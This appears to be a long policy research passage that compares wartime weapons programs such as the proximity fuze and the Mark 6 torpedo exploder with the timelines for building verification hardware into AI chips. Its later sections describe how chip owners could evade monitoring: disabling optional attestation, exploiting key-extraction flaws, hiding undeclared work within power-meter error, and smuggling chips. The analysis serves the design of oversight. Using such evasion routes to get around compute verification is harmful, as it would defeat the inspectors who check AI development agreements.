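A shortage of resources is the main rival explanation. Fandom's *Proximity fuze*, an online encyclopedia entry, says that the arms maker Rheinmetall "supposedly" stopped its fuze work in 1940 to free resources for other projects. NavWeaps reports that German work continued without success until the end of the war. Both accounts can be true if Rheinmetall stopped and others carried on.

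Germany would certainly have struggled to match American output. At five tubes each, 22 million fuzes needed 110 million tubes, about six months' output for the entire prewar American tube industry. But a shortage of factories cannot explain why Germany had no working prototype. Section T reached that stage with a pilot assembly line, and Germany could surely have spared one for a single design, though not easily for 40.

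Some of the designs were also unpromising. At least five were acoustic, including the Kranich, in which the sound of an aircraft's engine vibrated a reed and closed a switch. Sound takes about 0.06 seconds to travel 20 metres, and in that time a shell moving at 500 metres per second covers 30 metres. NDRC researchers turned to other methods partly because sound is so slow. German engineers intended the Kranich for guided missiles that never entered service either, so it would have gone unused even if it had worked perfectly.

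Allard's explanation and the shortage of resources may apply to different years. In 1940 German forces were on the offensive, and a fuze for shooting down bombers may not have seemed urgent. By 1943 Allied bombing had made the need obvious. American commanders feared such a weapon. Flight Journal quotes General Earle Partridge, who led a bomber division in Europe, as saying that German guns with proximity fuzes "would have given our formation a drubbing". But if Germany had started again in January 1943 and matched Section T's 29 months to first combat, its fuze would not have been in use until June 1945, a month after the surrender.

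In Japan's radar program, the effects of poor organization are hard to separate from those of scarcity. *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* (Price, 1985) describes severe shortages of research and production capacity, and almost complete separation between the Army's work and the Navy's. In January 1944 a submarine brought drawings and parts of the Würzburg, a German radar for aiming guns. The Army set out to copy it, and the Navy made its own version. When the war ended 19 months later, the Army had one Japanese-built prototype. The duplicate work occupied engineers who were already scarce, which made the duplication more harmful.

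### Britain: the idea without the factories

W. A. S. Butement, a British Army radar designer, proposed a radio fuze on 30 October 1939, ten months before the NDRC set up Section T. In one version, an operator on the ground would track the shell by radar and signal it to explode. In the other, the fuze would carry its own transmitter and respond to the beat between the signal it sent and the echo from the target, as the American fuze later did.

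His group tested the circuit in a laboratory by moving a sheet of tin near it. They then connected it to a camera on a tower, so that the circuit triggered a photograph when it responded to a passing aircraft. The photographs showed how far away the aircraft was. By June 1940 they were firing prototypes in rockets at targets hung from balloons.

Britain still needed a tube that could survive being fired from a gun. The radio company Pye had been working on one since September 1939, but its tubes became reliable only on 6 August 1941. Section T had heard an oscillator transmit throughout a shell's flight that April, so Britain's tubes were about three months behind. Britain had already turned to American manufacturers for small tubes in quantity, ordering 20,000 of the hearing-aid type in 1940.

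According to the Ministry of Supply's announcement in *Anti-Aircraft Fuse*, American factories made every radio proximity fuze used in action. A three-month delay can't account for that. Britain had the idea first and nearly kept up on the hardest component, but it produced no such fuzes for service. This suggests that factories mattered most after the prototype, whereas the research of 1939 and 1940 had needed a few scientists, a camera and some rockets.

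Still, Britain never tried to mass-produce the fuze. It gave its results to the Americans in September 1940, and once the Americans were making progress, a second production program would have taken British engineers away from radar. Nobody knows how Britain would have managed alone. Allen, writing for the Warfare History Network, says the British concentrated on photoelectric fuzes at first, so on their own they might also have lost time on the wrong method.

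Butement's earlier career shows how a device can be delayed for lack of a customer rather than lack of an idea or a factory. In January 1931 he and a colleague, P. E. Pollard, built a small model of a pulsed radar for finding ships. The War Office wasn't interested and told them to work on other things. Five years later, after the Air Ministry had taken up radar, the Army sent the same two men to join the work.

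### The Mark 6 exploder

The American torpedo case is a more controlled comparison. The Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for both the proximity fuze and the Mark 6 magnetic exploder, and Admiral William Blandy headed it from 1941 to 1943, when the fuze reached the fleet and the exploder's faults came to light.

The Mark 6 exploder was meant to set off a torpedo underneath a ship. Warships had thick armor on their sides but not on their bottoms, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute, an explosion a few feet below the hull could break a ship's back. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field. As the torpedo passed through the distorted field, the changing field produced a voltage in coils inside the exploder. Vacuum tubes amplified the voltage and released the firing pin. If the torpedo hit the ship's side instead, the shock released the same pin.

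The exploder had much in common with the fuze. It used thyratrons, which General Electric developed for it in the 1920s, and it had a safety delay. A small turbine moved the detonator into place over the first 450 yards, which took about 17 seconds at the torpedo's top speed of 46 knots, and the tubes warmed up during that time. The exploder weighed 91 pounds and was far easier to fit into a torpedo than the fuze was to fit into a shell.

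The Bureau began the project on 30 June 1922. According to *Torpedoes*, another chapter of Rowland and Boyd's history (online at ibiblio), the first torpedo fired with the new exploder sank an old submarine on 8 May 1926. The Navy did not fire another torpedo with this exploder and a live warhead at a target until the war, more than 15 years later.

Even that single success is in some doubt. The U.S. Naval Institute says two torpedoes were fired, and gives the date as 26 May. The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*, which defends the Bureau, counts the live tests of 1926 as a 50 percent success and points out that the proximity fuze needed only 50 percent to enter production. But if one of two torpedoes worked, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. Section T also kept firing fuzes by the hundred after its 52 percent result, while the torpedo station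 at Newport, Rhode Island, stopped its live tests.

Newport did keep running tests that left the target undamaged, mostly at one magnetic latitude. The location mattered because the earth's magnetic field is steep near the poles and nearly level at the equator, so a hull distorts it differently in different places. The designers made the exploder with northern waters in mind, but the Navy later used it in the South Pacific.

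Secrecy kept other people from finding the faults. The Bureau issued its torpedoes with a dummy exploder, the Mark 5, which was identical except for the magnetic feature, and the fleet did not know that the magnetic exploder existed. In 1939 Newport reported unexplained early explosions. A physicist spent about a week there, found four causes and told the Bureau that the engineers were not testing the device properly. The corrections the Bureau ordered were inadequate. It began issuing the exploder to the fleet only in the summer of 1941. Britain, Germany and Italy already had magnetic exploders.

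### Faults that hid other faults

American submarines entered World War II with the Mark 14 torpedo, which carried the Mark 6 exploder. The torpedo had three main defects, each of which made the others harder to detect.

| Defect | What concealed it | How it came to light | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | A depth recorder with the same error | Firing through nets, summer 1942 | Shallower settings, from August 1942 |
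| Magnetic feature fired too early | Torpedoes passing too far below the hull | Shallower running, from August 1942 | Switched off, July 1943 |
| Firing pin jammed in a direct hit | Misses and early explosions | Duds, summer 1943 | Lighter pin and stronger spring, September 1943 |

Newport's test for the depth fault was bad because its depth recorder had the same flaw as the torpedo. Both measured depth by water pressure, which changes at the hull as water flows past. When the station fired torpedoes through nets and got a different depth, its staff trusted the recorder. In 1938, destroyer crews in 90 feet of water off California saw practice torpedoes surface with mud on their noses, and an officer from the Bureau blamed poor maintenance.

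Reports from the war were also misleading, because an early explosion looked much like a hit through a periscope. Defense Media Network says that submariners fired 1,442 torpedoes in the Pacific in 1942 and claimed 211 ships, a count that postwar study of Japanese records reduced to 109. Submariners thought that about 10 percent of torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2 percent.

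As late as mid-1943, a report from the submarine command at Pearl Harbor listed only nine failures of the contact mechanism in more than 1,800 shots. At that rate, the odds of three independent duds in a row would be about one in eight million. On 24 July, the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large oil tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only its first two salvos exploded. The captain took his last torpedo home for inspection.

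Admiral Nimitz happened to order the magnetic feature switched off that same day, according to Rowland and Boyd. NavWeaps dates the order to June and adds that many captains had already been switching it off once they were out of sight of land. Submariners at Pearl Harbor fired torpedoes into a cliff and dropped dummy warheads on steel plates. They found that a square hit, the best kind of shot, pressed the pin so hard against its guides that it could not strike the cap properly.

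The last of these fixes came 21 months after Pearl Harbor, although a few simple tests exposed the faults. The Bureau improved the magnetic feature, but submariners would not use it, and according to NavWeaps, navies still distrusted magnetic exploders 30 years after the war.

Cost may explain some of the neglect. A Mark 15, the similar torpedo for destroyers, cost $10,000, and a realistic test of the magnetic exploder also required a ship to sink. But the tests that eventually identified the faults used fishing-style nets, a cliff and some steel plate, which the Navy could have afforded in 1930. Budget cuts had also affected the magnetic exploder less than other underwater weapons.

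The device may have been too difficult for its time. German torpedoes had comparable faults, according to the Naval Submarine League, and Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, called the early German testing methods "criminal". The German case supports both explanations, difficulty and poor testing, because two navies failed at the same problem and both had tested badly. The jammed firing pin was an ordinary mechanical fault, though, so the device's difficulty probably doesn't explain it.

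Rowland and Boyd write that even with its depth fault the Mark 14 got better results than British or German torpedoes. They also write that some captains hit with more than 60 percent of their shots while others using the same equipment managed less than 10, so the Bureau had some reason to suspect the crews. Blandy still told Newport that it should have done the work years earlier, and he ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device as standard before testing it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

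### Faster work by the same bureau

The Bureau's electric torpedoes allow an even closer comparison. Electric torpedoes left no trail of bubbles and looked easier to mass-produce. The Sperry company was developing one during the First World War, but the Bureau ended the contract in February 1918, four months before a test model was due. The Bureau objected to paying for whatever experiments the company thought necessary, although OSRD's contracts later worked in much the same way. The project moved to the Navy's workshops, where one machinist worked on it for more than three years when he had no other duties. In 1928 the prototype sank on the test range and was lost for two years. The Bureau closed the project in 1931.

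The Navy tried again in 1941 and divided work on the new Mark 2 torpedo among Newport, General Electric and a battery company, which could not coordinate their schedules. In March 1942 it gave Westinghouse a separate project, the Mark 18, which would copy a captured German torpedo. Westinghouse delivered test models within four months, and the fleet received its first Mark 18s in May 1943, 14 months after the project began. Newport's Mark 2 was still experimental when the war ended.

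Both groups could study the same German torpedo, so access to a working design doesn't explain the difference. Putting one company in charge probably helped. Westinghouse also had the easier task, since it could use standard American controls and accept a speed of 29 knots, compared with 46 for the Mark 14. Mark 18s made up at least 65 percent of the torpedoes American submarines fired in the last six months of the war.

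The Bureau was quick with rockets too. A group at the California Institute of Technology, working for the NDRC, designed the Mousetrap, a launcher that threw small bombs ahead of a ship at a submerged submarine. After sea trials of about 20 rounds in early spring 1942, the institute built the first launchers itself while the Bureau looked for manufacturers. Rowland and Boyd call this "crash" production and count 100 installations by November. The group had a head start because it took the bomb from a British weapon and modeled the motor on a British rocket.

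Speed did not guarantee a useful weapon. The same group developed the retrobomb, which an aircraft fired backward so that it fell straight down on a submarine. It went from experimental models in mid-1942 to the squadrons in late 1943. Soon afterwards U-boats began staying on the surface to fight aircraft, and pilots flying low over them with retrobombs became easy targets.

### Keeping the fuze from the enemy

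Secrecy affected the fuze differently. The Navy tested it constantly and trained the crews who fired it, but kept it away from places where an enemy could recover a dud. At first, Allied forces fired it only over water. In the summer of 1944, British gunners used it against V-1 flying bombs from a narrow strip along the coast, where duds fell into the sea. The share of V-1s they shot down there rose from 17 to 74 percent during the campaign, though new radar and computers also contributed. Price gives an average of 156 proximity-fuzed shells per V-1, compared with about 2,800 shells with older fuzes.

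Field artillery did not use the fuze until December 1944, 23 months after the Helena's first success with it. General Eisenhower demanded it, and his gunners fired about 200,000 shells fitted with it in the Battle of the Bulge, bursting them just above German infantry. Secrecy may not explain the whole delay, since the Army may not have asked for howitzer fuzes until late 1943. But the secrecy ban kept a finished weapon out of the land war in Europe for at least part of 1944.

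During that battle the Germans captured an ammunition dump with large numbers of the fuzes. They had little chance of copying the fuze before the war in Europe ended less than five months later, since American engineers had needed more than a year to adapt their own fuze to a British shell. Jamming was a more immediate danger because it could take far less work.

### The jamming tests

A jammer can imitate the beat that sets off the fuze by transmitting a wave a few hundred hertz away from the fuze's own frequency. Its signal also has a strength advantage over an echo because it travels only one way.

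Vannevar Bush and Alfred Loomis asked Winfield Salisbury, a physicist at Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory, to try jamming the proximity fuze. Salisbury recalled in *Proximity Fuse Jamming* that Tuve was assuring the military that nobody could interfere with the fuze, but Bush and Loomis doubted him. They told Salisbury to report only to them and to keep his work from the armed services, because they feared that officers would refuse to use a fuze they knew to be vulnerable.

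At a test site in North Carolina, Tuve's staff fired shells almost straight up. With the jammer off, the fuzes worked about 30 to 40 feet above the ground on the way down. Salisbury then tuned his transmitter to the frequency he had heard from a shell, and the next few went off at about 4,000 feet. Tuve suggested a bad batch. They switched off the jammer, fired several more, and the bursts returned to 30 feet, which made a bad batch very unlikely. Tuve still would not accept it. (According to WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo*, Tuve knew little about this project, which is hard to square with Salisbury's account.)

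After the Germans captured the dump, the Army Air Forces asked engineers at Wright Field in Ohio for a jammer. The engineers specialized in countermeasures but had never heard of the fuze. One of them, Jack Bowers, told Price that when he asked why nobody had already built a jammer, he learned that the developers had tested the fuze and concluded that it could not be jammed. His group built a jammer in two weeks. It swept back and forth across the fuzes' whole band, from 180 to 220 MHz, because a crew could not know the frequency of each approaching shell.

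The Air Forces put the jamming equipment in a B-17 bomber and fired about 1,600 live shells toward it over three months in Florida. The gunners aimed slightly to one side, and in the later shots the offset was 12 thousandths of a radian, or 240 feet at a range of 20,000 feet. Most of the shells that the crew described burst well below the aircraft, but some exploded near its altitude because the jammer's sweep reached their frequency late. The testers concluded that jamming could significantly reduce the fuze's effectiveness, though Price gives no percentage.

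Salisbury believed that the Germans never recognized what they had captured, because their engineers had told them that no such fuze could survive being fired from a gun. He doesn't say how he knew, and Germany's own fuze projects suggest that not everyone there agreed. Whatever the reason, Allied gunners never faced German jamming. Bush and Loomis had hidden a known weakness from the people who would rely on the fuze, much as the Bureau had hidden the magnetic exploder from its crews, although they had at least had the weakness measured first.

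### Comparing the cases

| Case | Competing designs | One group in charge | Committed customer | Realistic tests before wide use | Factories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American gun fuze | Several, then one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Available | Combat in 29 months |
| SCR-584 radar | Few | Partly | Yes | Yes | Available after training | Combat in 40 months |
| German fuzes | 30 to 50 | No | Doubtful at first | Unknown | Scarce | None in service |
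| British gun fuze | Several | Unknown | Yes | In rockets only | Scarce | Production left to America |
| Japanese Würzburg copies | Two | No | Yes | Not reached | Scarce | One prototype |
| Mark 6 exploder | Several, then one | Yes | Yes, but crews not told | No | Small workshops | Magnetic feature abandoned |
| Mark 18 torpedo | Two projects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Available | In the fleet in 14 months |

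The evidence is strongest for the importance of realistic testing. The Mark 6 had a capable manufacturer, steady funding, a customer that badly wanted it and, after December 1941, wartime urgency, but these did not make up for 15 years without a live test.

The comparison also supports putting one group in charge, provided outsiders can check its work. Divided work went badly in Japan and on the Mark 2 torpedo, and probably in Germany. But Newport had sole charge of the Mark 6, and its mistakes were harder to correct because nobody outside could check them. Section T also led its own project, but naval officers monitored its work and staff at a proving ground counted its duds.

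Having many competing designs was not enough to produce speed, since Germany had more than any other country. Factories seem to matter mainly after the prototype stage, though the evidence for this comes largely from Britain, which had an ally willing to do the manufacturing.

These seven cases are too few to rank the five conditions. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations. Scarce factories also appear only in countries under heavy strain from the war, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Only one case, Sperry's canceled torpedo of 1918, bears on quick, flexible contracts, and that project also lacked a good enough battery, a problem no contract could have solved by itself.

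## Engineering evidence: adding a verification feature to an AI chip

Engineers could add a verification feature at several places in an AI chip or the system around it. The die, which carries the chip's circuits, shares a package with its memory. The package sits on a circuit board inside a server, and network links join many servers into a cluster. Firmware, the basic software that starts and controls the chip, is the easiest part to change. A feature on the die could monitor the chip's work best, but it would take the longest to build, and engineers couldn't add it to chips that had already left the factory.

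| Level | What would have to change | Use on chips already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Software that the chipmaker signs | Yes, if the chip has the right circuits |
| Board or server | A new board, or a sensor in an existing server | Sensors only |
| Network link | A monitoring device between servers | Yes, with a limited view |
| Package | An extra processor and a tamper-proof enclosure | Difficult |
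| Die | The chip's own circuits | No |

### What current chips can already attest

Some verification would need no new hardware, because new firmware or drivers could use security features that chips already have (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). With secure boot, a chip checks the signature on its firmware and runs only versions its maker has approved. Confidential computing shields a program and its data from everyone else with access to the machine, including the company that owns it. The hardware then signs an attestation that identifies the program that produced a result.

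Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, built confidential computing into its H100 chips and the Blackwell generation that followed, according to the Center for a New American Security's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Google and Huawei have also built or announced versions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has used the technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic.

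The same features could support a cheap location check. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its private key. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. CNAS cites an estimate that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million.

A complete record of the chip's work is harder to produce. An attestation can show that a particular program ran on a particular chip, but an inspector also needs to know that nothing else ran there. If the feature is optional, the owner can attest to the permitted jobs and switch it off for the forbidden ones. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues outline a design in which secure boot is permanent and the firmware issues a certificate for every job. The firmware would also have to recognize models and data that the owner had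 disguised, and nobody has solved that problem yet.

Chipmakers designed these features to protect cloud customers from hackers or a dishonest employee, but an inspector has to worry about a government that controls the building, the servers and the staff. CNAS warns that confidential computing on the H100 cannot withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies, though the count also depends on how hard people looked. In 2025, academic researchers extracted signing keys from Intel server processors by attaching equipment to a server's memory. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected server processor as well as the AI chip, so a weakness in one can undermine the other. Firmware updates can repair some faults, but not those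 in the circuits or in startup code written permanently into the chip.

### Boards, network devices and packages

A new circuit board could carry a small processor that computes a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, each time they are sent to the AI chip. Training keeps changing the weights, while a finished model can answer questions for months with the same ones. Many thousands of different fingerprints in a month would therefore suggest that the chip had done training, and a handful would suggest that it had not. This evidence is weak by itself, because the chip can also update weights in the memory inside its package, where the board's processor cannot read them.

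The board's designer would have to route data past the new processor, and Nvidia may increasingly be that designer. In February 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* repeated a market rumor that Nvidia would supply server makers with fully assembled trays, leaving them little to design themselves.

A power meter is much simpler and could go into a server that is already running. Suppose each of 10,000 chips draws 1,000 watts when busy and 200 when idle, and the owner declares work for 8,000 of them. The chips should then draw 8.4 megawatts, so a reading of 10 megawatts would mean all 10,000 were busy. But a chip's power draw also depends on the job it is running. If the inspector's estimate could be off by 5 percent, the owner could hide the work of about 500 chips, or about 5,000 in a data center ten times as large. Baker and colleagues therefore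 think such external evidence suits agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing. That fraction becomes more dangerous over time, as better methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing.

Network taps would give more detail. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data, and a tap copies some of it for comparison with the job the owner declared. The comparison could support the declaration or expose a large hidden job. The tap would have to keep only a random sample because there is too much data to store. Nvidia (2026) gives speeds of up to 800 gigabits per second for the network processors in its newest systems, and a link at that speed carries about 8.6 million gigabytes a day. The inspector would also need the data unencrypted or the key to decrypt it.

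A tap between servers also misses the traffic among chips inside each server. Baker and colleagues write that capturing all communication between chips would require engineers to modify advanced communication hardware that is proprietary or shares a package with the AI chip. The add-on would then depend on the chipmaker's schedule.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose adding verification at about the level of the chip package, by sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, secure processor. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could record, encrypt or block it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a detector would cause the secret keys to be erased and could permanently disable the AI chip by burning out microscopic fuses on it. The device could prove, without revealing the model, that a training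 run stayed below an agreed amount of computing or excluded certain kinds of data.

In this design, the secure processor has to keep up with the chip's data, and the enclosure has to let out the heat. The Institute for Progress (IFP) also lists an interlock, a connection to the AI chip's data path that would allow verification without trusting the rest of the hardware. Adding that connection would probably require the chipmaker's help. The secure processor is programmable, so engineers could start building it before governments had agreed on the rules. Later firmware updates would supply the rules, and each update would need signatures from a set number of the parties.

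A feature on the die could provide the most complete evidence, because it could follow the chip's code and data directly. Its certificates could state which data and code produced a given model. Security experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues often recommended reserving a region of the chip for security alone, because a simpler circuit is easier to secure. Nvidia's chips instead use a processor with broader duties, and adding a dedicated region would require developing a new die.

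### From specification to shipment

Development starts with a specification. For a verification feature, this would set out what to log, where to keep the private key and which attacks to resist. Engineers then describe the circuits in code, which software turns into a layout of transistors and wires. As they work, the engineers check the design by simulating the circuits, running parts of them on reprogrammable chips and proving some properties mathematically.

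More engineers and computers can shorten these early steps, up to a point, because teams can work on different parts of the chip at once. But a late change to the specification still requires a lot of extra work. If a logging circuit taps the path between the chip and its memory, for example, engineers have to check again that every signal on that path still arrives in time.

After tape-out, the work becomes mostly serial. The factory makes masks, which act as stencils for the circuit patterns, and builds up the chip on a silicon wafer one layer at a time. Each layer rests on the one below, so a second production line would make more chips but would not deliver the first one sooner. Engineers then test the first silicon. They can sometimes fix a wiring error by changing only the upper layers on half-finished wafers that the factory has held back. Fixing an error in the transistors requires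 restarting fabrication. Good dies go into packages with their memory, and customers test complete systems before buying in quantity, a step called qualification.

Nvidia's Rubin generation gives recent dates for the later steps.

| Steps | Rubin dates | Time | Serial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, circuit design, design checking | Before August 2025 | Not public | Partly |
| Fabrication, first tests, packaging with memory, first samples | August 2025 to February 2026 | About 6 months | Yes |
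| Customer qualification, growth of production, first paid shipments | February to August 2026 | About 6 months | Partly |
| Redesign, if tests reveal a serious fault | Not confirmed | Up to another pass through fabrication | Yes |

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August 2025 that the Rubin chips were "in fab". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* explained that their designs were finished and that TSMC, Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, was producing them. The first samples reached customers in late February 2026, and Nvidia announced at the end of May that full production was starting. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* dates the first paid shipments of complete racks to August.

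So Rubin took at least 12 months from tape-out to paid shipment, and somewhat longer if tape-out came well before the August 2025 call. On that call, CJ Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, assumed in a question that it takes 12 months to go from starting a wafer to shipping a finished rack. He seems to have been describing routine production, which should go faster than a first batch.

The dates don't show whether Nvidia had to revise the chip. TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that trial production would begin in October and that the final design was expected by March 2026, which would leave time for changes based on early tests. If the report was right, Nvidia may have sent out its February samples while it was still adjusting the design.

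Chip companies already overlap some steps. Nvidia's partners prepare software and servers while they test samples, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it was keeping to its schedule of one new product a year. Unlike the fuze program, a crash program for chips would start from a schedule that commercial competition has already shortened, so it would probably have less time left to cut.

A decision to add new circuits to Nvidia's next generations of chips would have to come soon. TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. If Rubin Ultra also needs 12 months from tape-out to shipment, it has to tape out by December 2026 to ship in December 2027. That is almost certainly too soon for a feature that nobody has specified yet.

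Engineers would have a little more time with Feynman. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia durmuyor*, a Turkish technology report from August 2026, forecasts mass production in the second half of 2028. Rubin went from fabrication to the start of full production in about nine months. If Feynman takes as long, it will tape out between October 2027 and March 2028. Engineers starting in October 2026 would have 12 to 17 months to specify, design and check the feature, and would have to fit it into a chip that Nvidia was already developing in February 2026.

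The window could be longer, because Feynman will use new 3D stacking and custom memory, either of which could cause delays. *AI晶片Feynman將於輝達GTC大會亮相 全球首款採用台積電1.6奈米製程*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, cites industry sources who thought that customers might not receive the chips until 2029 or 2030. But a delay would give the feature's designers more time only if Nvidia had not already frozen the part of the chip they needed to change.

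### Trials in days and trials in months

According to Porter, at the height of the fuze program Section T could examine fired fuzes, change the design and fire new ones within two days. Rubin took about six months to go from fabrication to the first customer samples. Nvidia's own engineers would have had working chips sooner, but still only after months of fabrication. In the 29 months that the fuze took to reach combat, a team could complete about 440 two-day trials or four six-month ones. Section T never kept up its fastest pace for that long, but even a tenth of that pace would allow 44 trials.

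Chip engineers can make up for some of this difference before tape-out. Section T had no way to simulate a filament inside a fired shell, so it had to test by firing shells. A modern team can run a new security circuit on a reprogrammable chip, find a logical error and test the correction the same day. Simulation is less helpful for a complete AI chip. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating one costs about 10,000 times as much as running it. Simulation is also a poor guide to physical attacks. An attacker may learn a key from tiny variations in the finished chip's power use, which engineers can measure reliably only on the real hardware.

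Much of the hardware can be developed without waiting for a new die, which is the best reply to this pessimism. Engineers can produce a redesigned circuit board in weeks or months, and they can revise a power meter or network tap without changing the AI chip. Alongside their report, Petrie and colleagues described work on a prototype of their secure processor system that used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. The prototype was not meant to meet their full security requirements, and they expected the research as a whole to take several years. But it gave other researchers something to attack and improve, which was also the value of Section T's early fuzes.

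Nvidia's production shows how quickly the later stages can change. In late July and early August 2025 its suppliers converted factories from one Blackwell rack to its successor, and by the end of August they were making about 1,000 racks a week. They could do this because the racks shared an architecture and physical layout and the new chips were ready. A monitoring device could benefit in the same way if it fit the existing rack, but not if it changed the cooling or the links between chips.

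### Random failure and deliberate attack

The Navy could accept a fuze that worked 52 percent of the time because a gun fired many shells and most failures were accidental. If a logging feature failed at random on 48 percent of a data center's 10,000 chips, it would still be useful, because a forbidden job on 1,000 randomly chosen chips would leave records on about 520. But an owner who knew which 4,800 chips had failed could run the job on those and leave no record.

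Real attacks could do more damage. Chips of the same model share the same circuits, so a method that defeats one may well defeat them all. The feature could pass every factory test and still become useless once the chip's owner found a flaw, possibly without the inspector knowing.

The fuze's duds and its muzzle bursts, which the safety standard limited to one in a million rounds, were both accidents. Its vulnerability to jamming is a closer comparison for a verification feature, because it came to light only when Salisbury, working outside Tuve's group, set out to exploit it. Security experts told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Baker and colleagues also note that Nvidia had no standing program to pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

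Unlike the fuze, which had to be secret, a verification feature also has to be open, because the rival government must trust it too and be confident that it contains no hidden means of spying or sabotage. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose publishing the entire design. Each side would then have to confirm that the chips leaving the factory matched it, perhaps by scanning the circuits of a random sample. The fuze program had no such step, and engineers don't yet have a reliable way to confirm this match for complex chips.

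Even if its seal can be broken, the feature could be good enough against large-scale cheating, provided that breaking the seal leaves a mark an inspector can find. If an owner tampers with 1,000 of 10,000 chips and the inspector examines 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one is 99.5 percent (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If the owner tampers with only 100, the chance falls to about 39 percent, but 100 chips are of little use for the largest training runs. These inspections would not catch an attack carried out entirely in software.

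### Chips already in data centers

The first 5,000 proximity-fuzed shells were useful as soon as they reached the fleet, even though most guns were still firing time-fuzed shells. The first 5,000 AI chips with a verification feature would achieve much less, because an owner could run forbidden work on chips without it.

Millions of AI chips without the feature already exist. In August 2025, Nvidia's suppliers were making about 1,000 racks a week with 72 AI chips in each, which is 72,000 chips a week or 3.7 million a year. If a new die took two more years, about 7.5 million more chips would ship without the feature at that rate, and Nvidia expected the rate to rise. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s, an older and slower chip, as an example of what a leading developer uses for training. 7.5 million chips would be enough for about 75 clusters of that size.

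Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of the old chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped that many data center chips in 2023 alone, by one estimate, and the total has grown every year since.

Growth also makes the old chips a smaller share of the total. If the computing capacity shipped doubles every year, the first year of production with the feature would be about half of all capacity ever shipped, and the first two years about three-quarters. IFP is less hopeful and expects the data centers of the next few years to contain most of the AI hardware of the future. Even if growth continues, the old chips could still be used for a violation, because that depends on how many chips an owner can use, not on their share of the world's supply.

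Inspectors would therefore need another way to account for them. For new chips, they could pick random samples at the factory and check the location and owner of each sampled chip until it was destroyed. For old chips, they would have to start with sales records and the owners' declarations, which can be false. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A location check in firmware could make this harder, but only on chips that support it and whose keys remain secure.

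Once inspectors had found the chips, they could fit sensors to the servers. At the 2025 production rate, putting one on every chip would take 3.7 million sensors for a single year's output. One per rack would take only about 52,000, which would be far easier to manufacture, but one combined reading would then have to show what 72 chips were doing.

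## Published estimates of how fast verification hardware could be built

Published estimates of how long AI verification hardware would take range from a month or two to 12 years. Much of that range exists because the estimates are for different things, such as a software update, a working prototype, a chip that can resist a hostile government, or enough installed hardware to check an agreement. Nobody has completed a program of this kind, so all the figures are expert judgment.

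### Features built into the chip

*Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-end AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date. Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already have many of the necessary parts, and CNAS expected that moderate effort would fill most of the gaps. Physical security was the hard part, and CNAS estimated that the leading chip firms could make the hardware secure enough with 18 months to 4 years of work. Later authors often reuse this estimate.

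The CNAS estimate, from January 2024, is of the time needed once the firms begin work. No such chip existed eighteen months later, in July 2025, but this doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because the firms had not taken on the job.

CNAS also suggested releasing the technology in stages. Chipmakers would first update the firmware on exported chips. They would then make chips tamper-evident, so an inspector could see whether someone had opened one. Finally, they would make chips tamper-proof, so inspections would matter less.

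*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and gives the same 18 months to 4 years for a feature that counts a chip's calculations. It adds 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Both figures come from the CNAS report, so they are not new estimates.

Four years is a reasonable allowance for installation if the capacity shipped keeps doubling every year, because those four years of production would make up about 94 percent of the total (1 − 0.5⁴). Slower growth would make that share smaller.

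The extra circuits would take up little of the chip. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 security blocks, each using fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Most of the time in these estimates is for making the circuits secure and getting them into a product.

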